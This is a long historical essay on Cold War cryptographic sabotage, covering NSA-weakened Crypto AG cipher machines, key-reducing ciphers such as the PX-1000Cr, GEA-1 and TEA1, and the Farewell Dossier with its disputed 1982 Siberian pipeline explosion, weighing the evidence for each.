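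Much less is publicly known about the rigged electronic machines. The HC-520's key lengths and cycle are known, but in late 2025 Crypto Museum was still asking readers for a detailed description of any version of the H-460's cryptologic. The evidence that the NSA weakened these machines therefore comes mainly from the intelligence services' own histories and engineers' recollections.

One document from outside that circle supports it. In July 1988 a Cuban officer sent the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, an analysis of the H-460. The museum thinks Cuba could probably read at least some of the machine's traffic from 1984 on. If so, the weakness was real, and Cuba was exploiting it as well as the Americans and their partners.

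### The PX-1000Cr and the arithmetic of lost bits

Better technical evidence comes from an NSA cipher in another company's product. The PX-1000 was a pocket-sized message terminal from Text Lite, a small Dutch firm. It encrypted messages with DES, a published American standard with a 56-bit key, so journalists and businesses could buy strong encryption. In 1983, Philips withdrew the device at the NSA's request. The Americans bought the entire stock of 12,000 for 16.6 million guilders, and Philips released a new version, the PX-1000Cr, with a cipher from the NSA.

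The new cipher looked stronger than DES because its key had 64 bits. Crypto Museum's *PX-1000Cr algorithm* describes four shift registers, of 27, 29, 31 and 32 bits, whose outputs pass through eight nonlinear functions. The museum removed the memory chips from both versions and published their contents for others to examine.

*NSA's Backdoor of the PX1000-Cr* explains how Marsiske broke the device's encryption. The device filled its registers oddly. It took four key bits at a time, added their opposites, and used the resulting eight bits as if they were all new. Almost the whole starting state consisted of such pairs. The message format also helped him. The device used seven-bit characters, so the eighth bit of every character was predictable, and each character of intercepted text exposed one bit of the key stream.

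Marsiske then turned every part of the cipher into equations and gave them to a program that solves logical constraints. From 17 characters of intercepted text it recovered both the key and the message. His first correct run took 50 seconds, and a later version took less than four on a laptop. Crypto Museum's *NSA algorithm broken by Stef* (2022) points out that the same method doesn't work against DES. Nobody outside the NSA knows how the agency read the traffic in the 1980s, when such programs may not have existed.

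The museum's own reverse engineering led it to conclude that only 32 of the 64 key bits matter. Marsiske doesn't give that figure, and his attack doesn't depend on it. But the effect of such a loss is easy to calculate. Each key bit doubles the number of possible keys, so removing 32 bits divides the search by 2³², or 4,294,967,296. A year has 31,536,000 seconds, and

31,536,000 ÷ 4,294,967,296 ≈ 0.007.

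Cutting the effective length of a key from 64 bits to 32 would shorten a year-long search to about 0.007 seconds. A customer who never learned of the change would still be typing in the full key.

The same reduction appeared decades later in TETRA, a radio system that police and emergency services use in more than 100 countries. One of its secret algorithms, TEA1, was for export and civilian users and officially had an 80-bit key. In 2021 researchers at the Dutch firm Midnight Blue discovered that TEA1 cut the key to 32 bits internally. They could break it in a minute on an ordinary laptop, and in 12 hours on a laptop from 1998.

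A third example is less clear. The draft *Description of the NSA manipulated SBT algorithm* (stf, 2024) analyzes another device in which an NSA algorithm replaced DES. The device's 15-character key provides about 80 bits, but only 56 remain in use after the first step, the same number as in DES. The draft does not present a practical break. It also describes how the change was concealed. The software calculates a checksum, a number that normally changes when someone alters the code. Whoever changed this software also altered the checksum routine, so the new version gave the same number as the original.

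### GEA-1 and weakness by construction

A serious flaw in a secret cipher may be a design mistake rather than sabotage. Driessen (2021) examined secret designs in mobile phones, satellite phones and electronic locks, and found severe flaws even in the newer ones. A claim of sabotage therefore needs evidence that the flaw is unlikely to be an accident.

Researchers have done this for GEA-1, a cipher from 1998 that protected early mobile internet connections. The European telecommunications standards body ETSI designed it with a 64-bit key. The cipher has three shift registers, A, B and C, with 31, 32 and 33 cells. A separate scrambling stage first turns the key into a 64-bit seed. This seed then fills all three registers, starting from a different position for each.

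Each register can start in any state except all zeros, so an engineer checking them one at a time would find nothing wrong. The weakness is in how registers A and C start together. They have 64 cells between them and should be able to start in about 2⁶⁴ combinations, but the loading procedure can produce only 2⁴⁰. An attacker can therefore tabulate what register B would contribute from each of its 2³² starting states, then search the 2⁴⁰ combinations of A and C for a match. This search is about 17 million times shorter than trying every key.

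Schneier (2021) quotes the discoverers' judgment in *Intentional Flaw in GPRS Encryption Algorithm GEA-1* that this weakness was "highly unlikely to occur by chance". They had tested about a million randomly chosen sets of registers. The worst lost 11 bits in this way, while GEA-1 loses 24. Beierle, Beyne and colleagues estimate in *Constructing and Deconstructing Intentional Weaknesses in Symmetric Ciphers* that finding such registers by chance would have taken about 2⁴⁷ attempts, a prohibitive amount of computing in the 1990s. They also show how a designer could have found them with little computing, by choosing the overlap first, then looking for registers that produce it.

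GEA-1 was probably weakened to comply with European export rules, which restricted strong encryption at the time. It therefore provides little evidence of the NSA's methods in the 1970s. It does show that a designer can combine ordinary parts into a cipher with a large hidden weakness, and that proving intent takes a good deal of mathematics even when the full design is available.

### Why testing missed it

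Statistical tests check whether a key stream looks random by counting ones and zeros, looking for patterns that appear too often, and measuring how long runs of the same bit last. The four-cell register above does well on the simplest of these tests, even though eight bits of its output are enough to predict the rest. Its cycle has eight ones and seven zeros, and every four-bit pattern except 0000 appears exactly once.

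Making the register longer doesn't remove the problem. The digits of pi pass the usual tests for randomness, but anyone who recognises them can calculate the next one. A test can only detect the kinds of regularity its designer thought of. Checking the combined starting states of registers A and C would reveal the weakness in GEA-1, but nobody would run that check unless they already suspected this kind of weakness.

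A buyer who wanted to check a machine's cipher for weaknesses needed cryptanalysts and computers, and few buyers had either. According to Crypto Museum, even West German intelligence could not afford a supercomputer until at least 1985. The NSA often weakened a cipher just enough for its own computers to break it, assuming that nobody else had comparable ones.

The H-460 shows that access to a machine's hardware could be of little help in breaking it. German specialists knew its circuits after the Siemens redesign, but in November 1972 the ZfCh still had to ask the NSA how to break it, and the NSA refused. The following spring the NSA agreed to explain, on condition that nobody wrote anything down. Ordinary customers knew less than the German specialists, because the product was sealed and its algorithm was secret, so they had to rely on the manufacturer's word.

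### Why open review made it harder

Secrecy was normal for government ciphers, so customers would not have found it suspicious that Crypto AG kept its algorithms secret. DES, which became an American standard in 1977, was an alternative whose specification anyone could read, check for flaws and build into a product. The government did influence its design, and Beierle and colleagues list its 56-bit key as a deliberate weakening, but anyone could see the key's length and work out how much computing it would take to try every key.

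Public ciphers gave university researchers algorithms to practise breaking, and their methods spread to the industry. The Crypto AG engineer who broke the HC-500 algorithm in 1979 had probably just attended a seminar by Martin Hellman, an American academic cryptographer. By the late 1980s a company or government could hire people who had learned such attacks as students. It could also compare a supplier's secret algorithm with a published one and ask why it needed the secret one.

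Published designs also get far more scrutiny than one customer could give them. NESSIE, a public European evaluation of ciphers in the early 2000s, selected none of the six stream ciphers submitted to it because analysts had found weaknesses in all of them. In 2007, researchers showed that the constants of Dual_EC, an American random-number generator, could conceal a backdoor. Other researchers have found unexplained structure in a table inside Kuznyechik, a Russian cipher standard. Crypto Museum considers it extremely difficult today to weaken an algorithm without academic reviewers noticing.

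GEA-1 and TEA1 lasted so long because their designs were secret. Outsiders had to extract the algorithms before they could analyse them, and by then the systems had been in service for years.

A published cipher can still contain a backdoor. A 2020 framework called MALICIOUS uses a cipher with an extra public input, known as a tweak. The designer picks a few special tweak values and builds the cipher around numbers calculated from them with a one-way function, so nobody can work back to the values. The cipher is easy to break when those values are used but behaves normally with all others. Beierle and colleagues have since built more natural-looking versions, including one based on AES, the successor to DES. However, an attacker who uses the backdoor risks revealing the special values to anyone watching.

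## Why years of suspicion did not end the Crypto AG operation

Several customers found weaknesses in their Crypto AG machines, although these were hard to detect. Austria and Yugoslavia had noticed one by 1974, Italy, Egypt and Syria by 1976, and the Argentine navy in 1979. Typically the customer complained, received a repair and continued using the company's equipment. The CIA kept the company for more than forty years after the first of these discoveries.

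### Repairs that left the machines readable

When a customer found a way to attack a machine, the standard response was a "fix". The NSA wrote a new algorithm that blocked the attack but that its own computers could still break, and Crypto AG supplied it as an improvement. When Italy and Egypt complained about the H-460 in 1976, the chief executive, Heinz Wagner, charmed them into accepting a fix. Wagner had come from Siemens knowing nothing about cryptography. Two years later Egypt complained about the T-450, a related machine for teleprinters, and got another fix from the NSA mathematician Dave Frasier.

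A customer could check that its own attack no longer worked, but it could not rule out that someone else had a better one. Crypto AG had also responded to the complaint with a prompt repair, as an honest manufacturer would have.

Jürg Spörndli, a Crypto AG engineer who did not know about the operation, found the 100-character attack on the HC-500 series in February 1979. According to Crypto Museum, the company had already sold more than 1,700 of these machines and could not risk another failure like the H-460. Frasier wrote the fix, which required soldering three new memory chips onto the circuit board of the portable model.

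That June the Argentine navy independently found the weakness and summoned Wagner to Buenos Aires. Argentina's military government was killing prisoners by throwing them out of aircraft, and Wagner feared they would kill him too. He offered the fix immediately. The Argentines accepted it, but they were more interested in reading their neighbours' messages, and wanted Crypto AG to promise not to warn those countries. A customer that finds a flaw in a widely sold machine has a reason to keep quiet about it, and Argentina's silence also suited the CIA and the BND.

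### Engineers who repaired the machines too well

Crypto AG's own engineers could do more damage to the operation than a complaining customer, because they sometimes fixed the weak machines. Austria and Yugoslavia found the weakness in the MCC-314, which encrypted many channels at once, in 1974, and Peter Frutiger, the head of research and development, then improved it. He then replaced the weak algorithm in Syria's CSE-280 voice encryptors. The NSA discovered this in late 1976, when it could no longer read the Syrian traffic.

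Wagner fired Frutiger on 10 March 1977, against the wishes of the NSA and the CIA. The agencies thought a resentful former employee could be very dangerous, and they tried to find him another job without his knowledge, but failed.

That year Frutiger told the Swiss federal police, through contacts from his military service, that German and American intelligence owned the company and were making it weaken machines for export. He was right on every point. According to GPDel, the Swiss parliament's oversight body, the army's signals office advised in April 1979 that a suspect machine be obtained abroad, but it took until 1982 to get one from a neighbouring country. A year later the office's specialists reported that they could neither prove nor rule out tampering, though the circuit did not match the description in the user documentation. The police had meanwhile shelved the idea of a criminal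 investigation, and the signals office turned to checking the machines that Switzerland used itself.

Frutiger gave a different account of his departure in February 2020, when he told a Swiss newspaper that he had known about the operation, worked with the CIA and the NSA, and resigned for reasons of conscience. The minutes of a 1975 meeting at Motorola, where he and two colleagues met NSA and CIA staff, support his claim that he knew about it. The two accounts of how he left cannot both be right, although he may have known about the operation and still repaired machines for customers.

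Other engineers caused similar trouble after he had gone. In 1978 Spörndli wrote his own fix for Egypt's T-450 that would have made it unbreakable. After an internal dispute, the company delivered Frasier's version instead. In November 1978, Yugoslav officials in Belgrade showed two Crypto AG employees how they had broken the MCC-314. The following month, two NSA staff flew to Frankfurt with a fix and learned that the company's engineers had already given the customer their own.

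The NSA thought Mengia Caflisch, whom Wagner hired in 1978, was too bright. She broke the repaired HC-500 algorithm and designed a data encryptor, the HC-740, whose messages the agency couldn't read. By the time the NSA had a weakened chip ready, production was too far along to stop, and the factory made 50 secure machines. The owners allowed them to be sold because the buyers were banks.

Management kept replacing the engineers' algorithms with weaker ones from outside, and many of the engineers grew suspicious. The CIA and the BND wanted a head of research who knew about the operation and could keep the engineers in check. Each service rejected the other's candidates, and after long disputes they settled for another man from Siemens, who could not cope with the secrecy. He began to drink, and the company dismissed him after a traffic accident.

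### Kjell-Ove Widman

The owners found Kjell-Ove Widman, a mathematics professor at Linköping, with help from the FRA, Sweden's signals intelligence service. He joined Crypto AG in about 1980 as its scientific adviser, reported directly to the chief executive and stayed for 15 years. Unlike Wagner, he could argue about an algorithm with angry customers and the company's own engineers. He also set conditions. He shared the technical secrets with Sweden and refused to weaken equipment for particular customers when he did not want to.

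Widman readily admitted faults. He told customers that the HC-500 algorithm dated from before his time and that he would now repair it. This led to a redesign in 1981, but the NSA could still read messages encrypted with the new version.

When Chile complained and threatened to buy from an American company, Datotek, Widman replied that Datotek would never get an export licence. He could say this safely because the NSA influenced the licensing. He also promised Chile a stronger algorithm of its own, and Chile stayed with Crypto AG.

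After the Falklands War of 1982, the Argentines learned that American and British intelligence had broken their systems, and they called Widman to Buenos Aires. They had been using two analogue voice scramblers, one from Datotek and one from Crypto AG, as well as Crypto AG's digital HC-500 machines. Widman plausibly blamed the scramblers, since analogue devices were notoriously insecure, but he also falsely told them that nobody had broken the digital machines. Argentina had found a hole in those machines only three years earlier, so it had better grounds for doubt than most customers. After a long debate, it accepted his explanation and kept buying.

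Egypt kept complaining, but when Widman questioned its specialists, they criticised features unrelated to security, and he could tell they were guessing. The Egyptians eventually switched to Mils Electronic, an Austrian company that the BND controlled at the time. Crypto Museum is unsure how far this control affected Mils's machines, most of which used one-time tape and were secure if operators used them properly.

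### From Reagan's speech to an arrest in Tehran

In April 1986 a bomb exploded in La Belle, a discotheque in West Berlin. President Reagan blamed Libya, ordered air strikes and told the public that his evidence was direct, precise and irrefutable. The next day, the Washington Post reported that the Americans had intercepted and decoded Libyan cables. Der Spiegel (1996) later linked this evidence to the suspicions about Crypto AG, whose customers included Libya.

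Reagan's 1986 speech may have exposed a source other than Crypto AG, since Dutch codebreakers recalled seeing Libyan traffic only from Gretag machines. But other governments didn't know which machine had exposed Libya's messages. Iran questioned Hans Bühler, Crypto AG's salesman there, about the affair but remained a customer. In 1988, the Americans could still read most of Iran's messages. Iran's war with Iraq, which lasted until that summer, may have made it a bad time to replace the cipher equipment.

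Hans Bühler was one of the company's top sales representatives, according to Crypto Museum's *Hans Bühler*. Iran arrested him on a routine trip in March 1992 and accused him of spying, bribery, illegal contacts and drinking alcohol. None of the charges concerned rigged machines. Bühler later told reporters that the Iranians had suspected a backdoor, according to Swissinfo's *No official outcry in Swiss Crypto spying affair*. The CIA came to believe that Iran had wanted someone to trade for an Iranian whom Switzerland had arrested over the murder of a former prime minister. If so, the arrest had little to do with the ciphers, even though it nearly exposed the operation.

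Iran set bail at $1 million. The CIA agreed to pay half, the White House overruled it the next day, and the BND paid the full amount. Bühler came home in January 1993, badly shaken, and felt that the company had done too little for him. Crypto AG fired him on 10 March, exactly sixteen years after it fired Frutiger. The secret owners thought both firings were mistakes.

Bühler contacted Frutiger and began talking to the press. The company settled with him for 250,000 Swiss francs, but in March 1994 he said on Swiss and Austrian television that the BND, not Siemens, was behind Crypto AG. The journalist Res Strehle published a book about the case that year. The company could not rebut a claim about its ownership by introducing a new algorithm, so it relied on denials and a restraining order.

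### What the Swiss authorities knew

The federal police questioned Bühler and 20 other people connected with the company in 1994. Only two could describe tampering, and the rest had just heard rumours. The police traced the company's ownership only as far as a Liechtenstein foundation with West German capital. They closed the case in May 1995 without opening criminal proceedings. In 1997, at Crypto AG's request, they sent the company a letter summarising their inconclusive findings, which it could have shown to customers who were still worried.

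Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known since autumn 1993 that foreign intelligence services were behind Crypto AG. According to GPDel's inquiry, published in November 2020, it told the police that it had no indication of this. In March 1994 it also sent the military minister, Kaspar Villiger, a note on the Bühler affair that did not mention the company's owners, although the head of the service knew who they were.

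The Swiss intelligence service was reading other countries' messages using what it had learned. Switzerland did not belong to the Maximator alliance, according to *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), so it could not get the algorithms through the alliance. GPDel concluded that the service had put its own intelligence gathering and its relations with the Americans ahead of law enforcement, a choice that politicians should have made.

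At any one time, only the head of the service and one or two colleagues knew the secret. In 2010 Markus Seiler, the first director of the merged Swiss intelligence service, heard about the weak machines and something about the American connection. In 2017 his staff explained how the service could exploit the machines, and he refused a written note about it. His successor commissioned a full internal paper in 2019. The service's head of intelligence collection, who had led the police investigation in 1994, was among those who received a copy that November.

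GPDel found that the service told no defence minister about the operation before 2019. One of those ministers, Guy Parmelin, was federal president in May 2021 when he signed the government's formal reply to the inquiry, the Schweizerischer Bundesrat's *Stellungnahme des Bundesrates* (2021).

The evidence about Villiger is less certain. According to the CIA history, management revealed who owned the company to one of its directors, the member of parliament Georg Stucky, and Stucky told Villiger. Stucky denied having known. Villiger thought he had discussed the company with Stucky but could not remember hearing about its owners. GPDel could not settle the matter.

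### The press gets closer

The owners had already been removing documents that could support such stories. James Bamford's 1982 book about the NSA drew on letters between Friedman and Hagelin, and the agency responded by removing sensitive papers from the library that held them. With Hagelin's consent, the CIA cleared his study of anything that linked him to American intelligence.

On 10 December 1995, The Baltimore Sun published an investigation by Scott Shane and Tom Bowman, who had obtained the minutes of the 1975 meeting at Motorola. The minutes listed Nora Mackebee, an NSA cryptographer, among the supposed consultants. The Sun was the local newspaper of many NSA employees, and some reportedly bought extra copies.

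Crypto AG issued a two-page denial. *Balto Sun Followup* (1995), a mailing-list post about the newspaper's next article, quotes the company's phrases "pure invention" and "old hearsay". The company also complained that the allegations repeated "tales which date back 25 or more years". The CIA and the BND had bought the company 25 years earlier. Because nobody had proved the earlier allegations, the company could dismiss the new ones as old stories.

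There were also fewer independent witnesses than there seemed to be. Der Spiegel quoted a former employee under a false name in 1996, and Crypto Museum believes that he was Frutiger, who had also gone to the police in 1977 and helped Bühler. In 1998 the journalist Wayne Madsen got most of the story right but wrote that the machines transmitted their secret keys along with the messages, which was true only of the CSE-280. A customer who tested another model would have found no keys in its messages and might have dismissed the rest of the article. Crypto AG's chief executive also argued that its Liechtenstein holding company made outside involvement impossible.

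By 2008 the allegations against Crypto AG were familiar to people who followed cryptography. One reader commenting on *NSA Backdoors in Crypto AG Ciphering Machines* (Schneier, 2008) wrote that they were about a decade old and plausible, and that it didn't matter whether they were true.

Proof came in February 2020, when the German broadcaster ZDF, The Washington Post and Swiss television reported on the CIA and BND histories. DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020) credited them with revealing "the entire story". Strehle told Swissinfo that people had known for more than 25 years about the company's work with the secret services, "but we could never prove it". The CIA had sold the company by then, so the disclosure did not end the operation. The governments that had bought the machines said very little because, as Swissinfo points out, any comment would have meant admitting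 their own negligence.

### Why customers stayed

The historian Jason Dymydiuk argues that the operation survived so many revelations because of the customers' geopolitical position, their limited resources and the brilliance of individual agents inside the company. In his view, other signals intelligence operations would have failed without this combination.

Suspicious customers kept buying from Crypto AG in large part because their resources were limited. Argentina and Yugoslavia had people who could find a flaw, but finding one is much easier than showing that a replacement machine has none. A country that wanted to build its own machines also needed designers and factories. Saddam Hussein insisted that Iraq build its own anyway, and Crypto AG lost most of its Iraqi business. Other governments also began making their own equipment, and in 1987 the company failed to make a profit for the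 first time since the purchase. Suspicion may have driven away more customers than the company's survival suggests, though a worldwide recession also hurt sales.

Geopolitics narrowed the choice of suppliers. Chile could not count on an American export licence, and Egypt left one secretly controlled company for another. But anyone could try Gretag, whose machines the NSA mostly failed to read, and Libya did. Customers could not tell which of the two Swiss companies, both with secret algorithms, was honest, and Crypto AG charged less and was spreading rumours about its rival. More money or better allies would not necessarily have given customers the information they lacked.

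Widman's skill helps most in explaining how the operation survived the early 1980s. Wagner and the NSA had contained the crises of 1976 to 1979 without him. He retired in January 1995, eleven months before the Baltimore Sun article and 23 years before the CIA sold the company. Other insiders made things worse, particularly when they fired Frutiger and Bühler.

Dymydiuk's three factors also leave out the help the operation got from its host country. In 1994 the Swiss police investigated whether Crypto AG's machines had been rigged, and officials in their own government knew the answer and withheld it. GPDel thought it obvious that the Americans understood how useful this help was. By sharing the secrets of the weak machines, they gave the Swiss service a reason to protect the company.

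## The Farewell Dossier and the technology doctored for the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union never bought from Crypto AG, and it stole much of the Western technology it needed. Unlike Crypto AG's customers, it could not complain to the supplier and get a repair when stolen technology failed. In the early 1980s the CIA reportedly exploited this by letting Soviet intelligence steal chips, turbines, plans and software that would later fail. The most famous alleged result is a huge explosion on a Siberian gas pipeline in 1982. There is good evidence for the theft, but the evidence for the sabotage comes from a few American officials who described it afterwards, and the explosion probably did not happen as one of them told it.

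### Line X and the export controls

In 1970 the KGB turned an existing department into Directorate T, which collected foreign science and technology. Its officers abroad were known as Line X. Much of the public information about them comes from *Duping the Soviets* (Weiss, 1996), an article in the CIA's own journal. Gus Weiss worked on the staff of the National Security Council, which advises the president, and proposed the sabotage himself, so he was partly describing his own achievement.

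The Military-Industrial Commission and the State Committee on Science and Technology decided what Soviet industry needed, and Line X's collectors went looking for it. East European services supplied about half of the material, according to Oleson (2024) in *Farewell Dossier*.

Détente, the easing of relations in the early 1970s, made it much easier for the Soviet Union to acquire American technology, because Soviet delegations could now tour American firms and laboratories. About a third of one agricultural delegation of 100 were known or suspected intelligence officers. A visitor to Boeing put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples. A group of leading figures in the Soviet computer industry got visas to visit a small watch company on Long Island. Three days before arriving, they asked to add nearly every American computer and semiconductor firm to the trip, too late for the Defense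 Department to object.

The Soviet Union could not simply buy the best equipment, because most of the NATO countries and Japan had agreed not to sell certain goods to communist countries. An international committee, COCOM, kept the list of these goods, and any member could veto another's request for an exception. In 1974 President Nixon approved a policy, based on a study that Weiss had led, that allowed sales of somewhat more powerful computers but banned sales of the largest ones and restricted the technology for making them. Soviet engineers could build their own computers, and Line X could steal the technology they lacked.

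Weiss and a few colleagues suspected a coordinated campaign of theft, but they knew of only scattered incidents, and the intelligence agencies told them there was no evidence. In one incident, the Commerce Department found that Line X was buying an embargoed computer through a company created for that single purchase. Officials intercepted the container and replaced the computer with sandbags and a note that Weiss thought unfit to print. The swap stopped one delivery, but the buyers knew as soon as they opened the container that they had to try elsewhere.

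### Vetrov

The proof came from Vladimir Vetrov, an engineer and KGB officer who had served in Paris from 1965 to 1970. He once crashed his car there while drunk, and Jacques Prévost, a French acquaintance in the electronics industry, helped him hide the damage from his superiors. Back in Moscow, Vetrov evaluated the material that Line X sent home from around the world. Around the beginning of 1981, he contacted Prévost and offered to spy for France.

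Vetrov chose the DST, a domestic counterintelligence service with little experience of running agents abroad, because he believed that the KGB had penetrated France's foreign intelligence service. The DST improvised, first using a French businessman in Moscow to collect documents. Later, a military attaché's wife swapped shopping baskets with Vetrov at a market. The CIA supplied a camera disguised as a pen. The French gave Vetrov an English codename, Farewell, so that the KGB would suspect the Americans or the British if it heard the name.

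Weiss wrote that Vetrov acted for ideological reasons. Vetrov's biographers, Sergei Kostin and Eric Raynaud, also found a stalled career, heavy drinking and a need for money, according to a 2012 review in the CIA journal's *Intel Officers Bookshelf 56.2*.

Within about a year Vetrov handed over 4,000 documents, according to Weiss, or 4,000 pages, according to Oleson. They named more than 200 Line X officers in ten KGB stations and gave over 100 leads to their sources. They also showed that Line X had met between two-thirds and three-quarters of its requirements, and listed those it had not yet met. In July 1981 President Mitterrand told President Reagan about the source at a summit in Ottawa, and the CIA had the material by August.

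In February 1982 Vetrov stabbed his mistress in a parked car and killed a man who had knocked on the window. A court sentenced him to 12 years for murder. He wrote to his wife from the prison camp, asking her to contact his French friends, but the KGB intercepted the letter. He confessed to spying after his interrogators promised he would only go to prison, but the authorities executed him.

Weiss dated Vetrov's execution to 1983 and Oleson to January 1983, but Kostin and Raynaud, who examined records and interviewed Vetrov's wife, put it in 1985. The later year is almost certainly right, and the usual date is 23 January 1985. The murder trial took place in the autumn of 1982, so an execution the following January would leave only a few months for the camp, the letter, the interrogation and a second trial. Weiss got a basic fact about his own side's most important source wrong, which is a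 reason to be cautious about his account of events inside the Soviet Union.

### What a shopping list gives a saboteur

With Vetrov's list, the Americans could prepare faulty versions of the items that Soviet industry still wanted and leave them where Line X was already looking. Line X officers would then believe that they had found the goods themselves while filling an order from Moscow. This largely removed the risks of wasting work on goods that the Soviets would not take and of arousing suspicion with an unexpected offer.

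The reports on what Line X had already stolen were also useful, because Soviet engineers could test a doctored chip against a genuine one only if they had already obtained a genuine one.

When a stolen machine broke down, a Soviet factory manager could complain only to the KGB, which had its reputation to protect. Oleson, citing the historian Derek Leebaert, writes that the KGB answered complaints by insisting the technology was the best in the West, and that managers took the blame for breakdowns. If so, the KGB helped hide the sabotage from its own government.

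### Weiss's plan and what it reportedly delivered

Weiss went to see William Casey, the CIA's director, in January 1982. He suggested that before taking the obvious step of expelling the Line X officers, the United States should supply the items on their list, altered to seem genuine on arrival and fail later. Casey liked the idea, and Reagan approved it. Oleson reports that Casey then told the secretaries of state, defense and commerce and the head of the FBI, but kept the plan from Congress and the White House chief of staff.

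According to Weiss, the CIA, the Defense Department and the FBI carried out the plan with help from American companies. Rigged computer chips ended up in Soviet military equipment, and a gas pipeline received flawed turbines. Defective plans disrupted production at chemical plants and a tractor factory. The Pentagon added misleading information about stealth aircraft, space defence and tactical aircraft.

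According to later accounts, the chips would pass Soviet quality tests before failing in use. Leebaert writes that Texas Instruments let the Soviets intercept a chip-testing machine in Rotterdam, and that it worked properly for a few months so that they would trust it.

No public document confirms any of these deliveries. Weiss attributed the account to the magazine Aviation Week, which published it in 1986, and his notes cite a 1995 book by Peter Schweizer. He may have known much more but been free to repeat only what was already in print. His article adds a participant's word to the press reports, but no evidence that an outsider could check. Kostin and Raynaud also wrote that the CIA fed false data to the KGB, but the CIA journal's reviewer pointed out that they could not document it.

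The more detailed accounts also provide little independent support. Alex French investigated Weiss's life for Wired in *The Secret History of a Cold War Mastermind* (2020), and Oleson took many details from that article. French had apparently used an unpublished monograph that Weiss gave to his friends, so a good part of the later literature traces back to Weiss, who proposed the plan.

One of Weiss's examples looks wrong. He wrote that the Soviet space shuttle was a design NASA had rejected, citing a conversation with NASA's administrator in his notes. Oleson adds that it never flew. But the Soviet shuttle, Buran, orbited the Earth without a crew in 1988 and landed safely. Its exterior closely resembled that of the shuttle NASA built. The Americans may also have given the Soviets a rejected design, but the Soviet programme still produced a working spacecraft.

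The CIA probably still delivered some doctored goods. It had the list and the president's approval, and several former officials describe the programme. It is not known how many of the goods Soviet industry installed or how much damage they did. Even the CIA's own files may contain few written records. Thomas Reed, who served with Weiss on the National Security Council, wrote that nobody kept written memoranda of the deliberations, according to the National Security Archive's *Agent Farewell and the Siberian Pipeline Explosion* (2013).

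### The expulsions

Western governments also acted on the dossier publicly. Casey sent his deputy to Europe to brief allied governments on Line X, and on 5 April 1983 France expelled 47 Soviet officials. Other countries followed. Weiss counted about 200 Soviet officers and sources, a total that combines expelled diplomats with agents whose names had become known. Oleson gives higher figures, with about 150 expulsions outside France and another 200 officers whom the KGB withdrew before anyone could act against them. Police also arrested some of the sources, including Manfred Rotsch, head of planning at a West German aircraft company.

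According to Weiss, the expulsions wrecked Soviet technology collection in Europe just as Reagan was expanding the American military. Losing so many officers is enough to explain a fall in what Soviet industry obtained from the West, whether or not any of the stolen chips were faulty. Claims that the sabotage crippled the Soviet economy tend to count the effects of the expulsions, and sometimes of falling oil prices, as effects of the sabotage.

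The expulsions also removed the people who were supposed to steal the doctored goods. Deliveries began a few months after January 1982, so the scheme had about a year before the French expulsions. It may have continued afterwards through military intelligence officers, some of whom escaped exposure. Unlike the partners in Crypto AG, who protected their access for decades, the Americans and their allies chose to end theirs quickly, and they probably gained more from doing so than from the sabotage.

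### The explosion in Siberia

On 2 February 2004 the columnist William Safire wrote in The New York Times that the CIA had blown up a Soviet pipeline with sabotaged software. Reed told the story at length the following month in his memoir, *At the Abyss*. Weiss had died in November 2003, so he could not confirm or deny it.

In Reed's version, the Soviets needed software to run the valves and compressors of a new trans-Siberian pipeline. The Americans refused to sell it, so the KGB sent someone to steal it from a Canadian supplier. Vetrov's material had warned the CIA, which altered the software with the Canadians' help. The software ran normally for a while, then reset pump speeds and valves to produce pressures too high for the pipe's joints and welds. The result was "the most monumental non-nuclear explosion and fire ever ...". Military commanders feared a missile launch or a small nuclear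 bomb, until Weiss told his colleagues not to worry.

The Washington Post's report on the book, which The Moscow Times ran as *CIA Sabotage 'Helped Crush Soviet Economy'*, noted that the CIA had approved publication. The approval supports the book's account less than it may seem to, because CIA reviewers check manuscripts for secrets and can approve an untrue story that contains none.

In his 1996 article, Weiss wrote that flawed turbines were installed on a gas pipeline, but he didn't mention software or an explosion. He may have left the explosion out because it was still secret. But his plan aimed at modest successes such as a turbine breaking down, and Reed's account could have grown out of such a breakdown over twenty years of retelling. Safire's column doesn't help decide between these explanations, because Safire and Weiss knew each other from their time in government.

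On the day the column appeared, *Safire* (2004), a post on the computer security blog Freedom to Tinker, warned that nothing yet corroborated the story. Nine years later, the National Security Archive had found no primary sources or American government documents on the explosion and had filed requests for them. Oleson retells the story as fact but admits in a note that the American government had released nothing to confirm it by 2024. Thomas Rid, a scholar of cyber conflict, found no press reports of such an explosion from 1982, though the press did report other Soviet pipeline accidents in those years. In *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2012), he called the evidence too "thin and questionable" for the explosion to count as a proven case of a logic bomb, which is hidden code set to do damage at a chosen moment.

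Vasily Pchelintsev, who ran the KGB office in the Tyumen region of Siberia in 1982, called the American account "rubbish" in The Moscow Times' *KGB Veteran Denies CIA Caused '82 Blast*. He did remember an explosion, about 50 kilometres from Tobolsk in April of that year. Builders had left out a bend to let the pipe expand and weights to hold it down in marshy ground. On a warm day the pipe rose out of the swamp and expanded. That night it shrank in the cold and snapped, and the flames set fire to a second pipeline 12 metres away. Pilots reported seeing the huge fire, but nobody was hurt. The city of Chelyabinsk lost its gas for a day while crews rebuilt the damaged sections.

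As a former KGB officer, Pchelintsev has reasons to deny that the CIA fooled his service, and he could speak only for his own region. His story even weakens one argument against Reed's, because the Soviet authorities had kept the Tobolsk fire out of the press and could have hidden another. But he described a specific accident, including its place, its cause and the government commission that investigated it, and Reed gave no comparable details.

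In another version, from an anonymous source, a Russian engineer raised the pressure in a leaking pipeline until a passing train set off the gas. This closely resembles the disaster near Ufa in June 1989, when leaking gas exploded around two passenger trains and killed hundreds of people. Someone apparently dated a real accident seven years too early, and Reed could have made a similar mistake with the Tobolsk fire.

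### Whether the software could have done it

Reed told an interviewer that the software ran for four or five months before the sabotage took effect, and he dated the explosion to the summer of 1982. Weiss first proposed the operation in January. Even for an explosion at the end of August, the software had to be running by the end of April. That leaves about three months for Reagan to approve the plan, for programmers to write the hidden code, and for the KGB to steal the software, check it and install it. An explosion in June would leave almost no time for these steps. The Tobolsk fire came only three months after Weiss's proposal, so the sabotage that Reed described cannot have caused it.

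The pipeline's dates are also a problem for Reed's account. He wrote that the sabotage was meant to cut Soviet earnings from gas exports, and that he had expected leaks "all the way from Siberia to Germany". But the online essay *The CIA Says it Blew up a Russian Gas Pipeline in 1982* dates the start of construction on the new export line to Western Europe to mid-1982, and the first gas delivered through it to January 1984. The essay strongly favours the Soviet side, but its dates fit Pchelintsev's statement that the burned pipelines were not part of the export route. Oleson's claim that the explosion cost Moscow billions in hard currency can't be right if it happened on a line that wasn't yet carrying gas.

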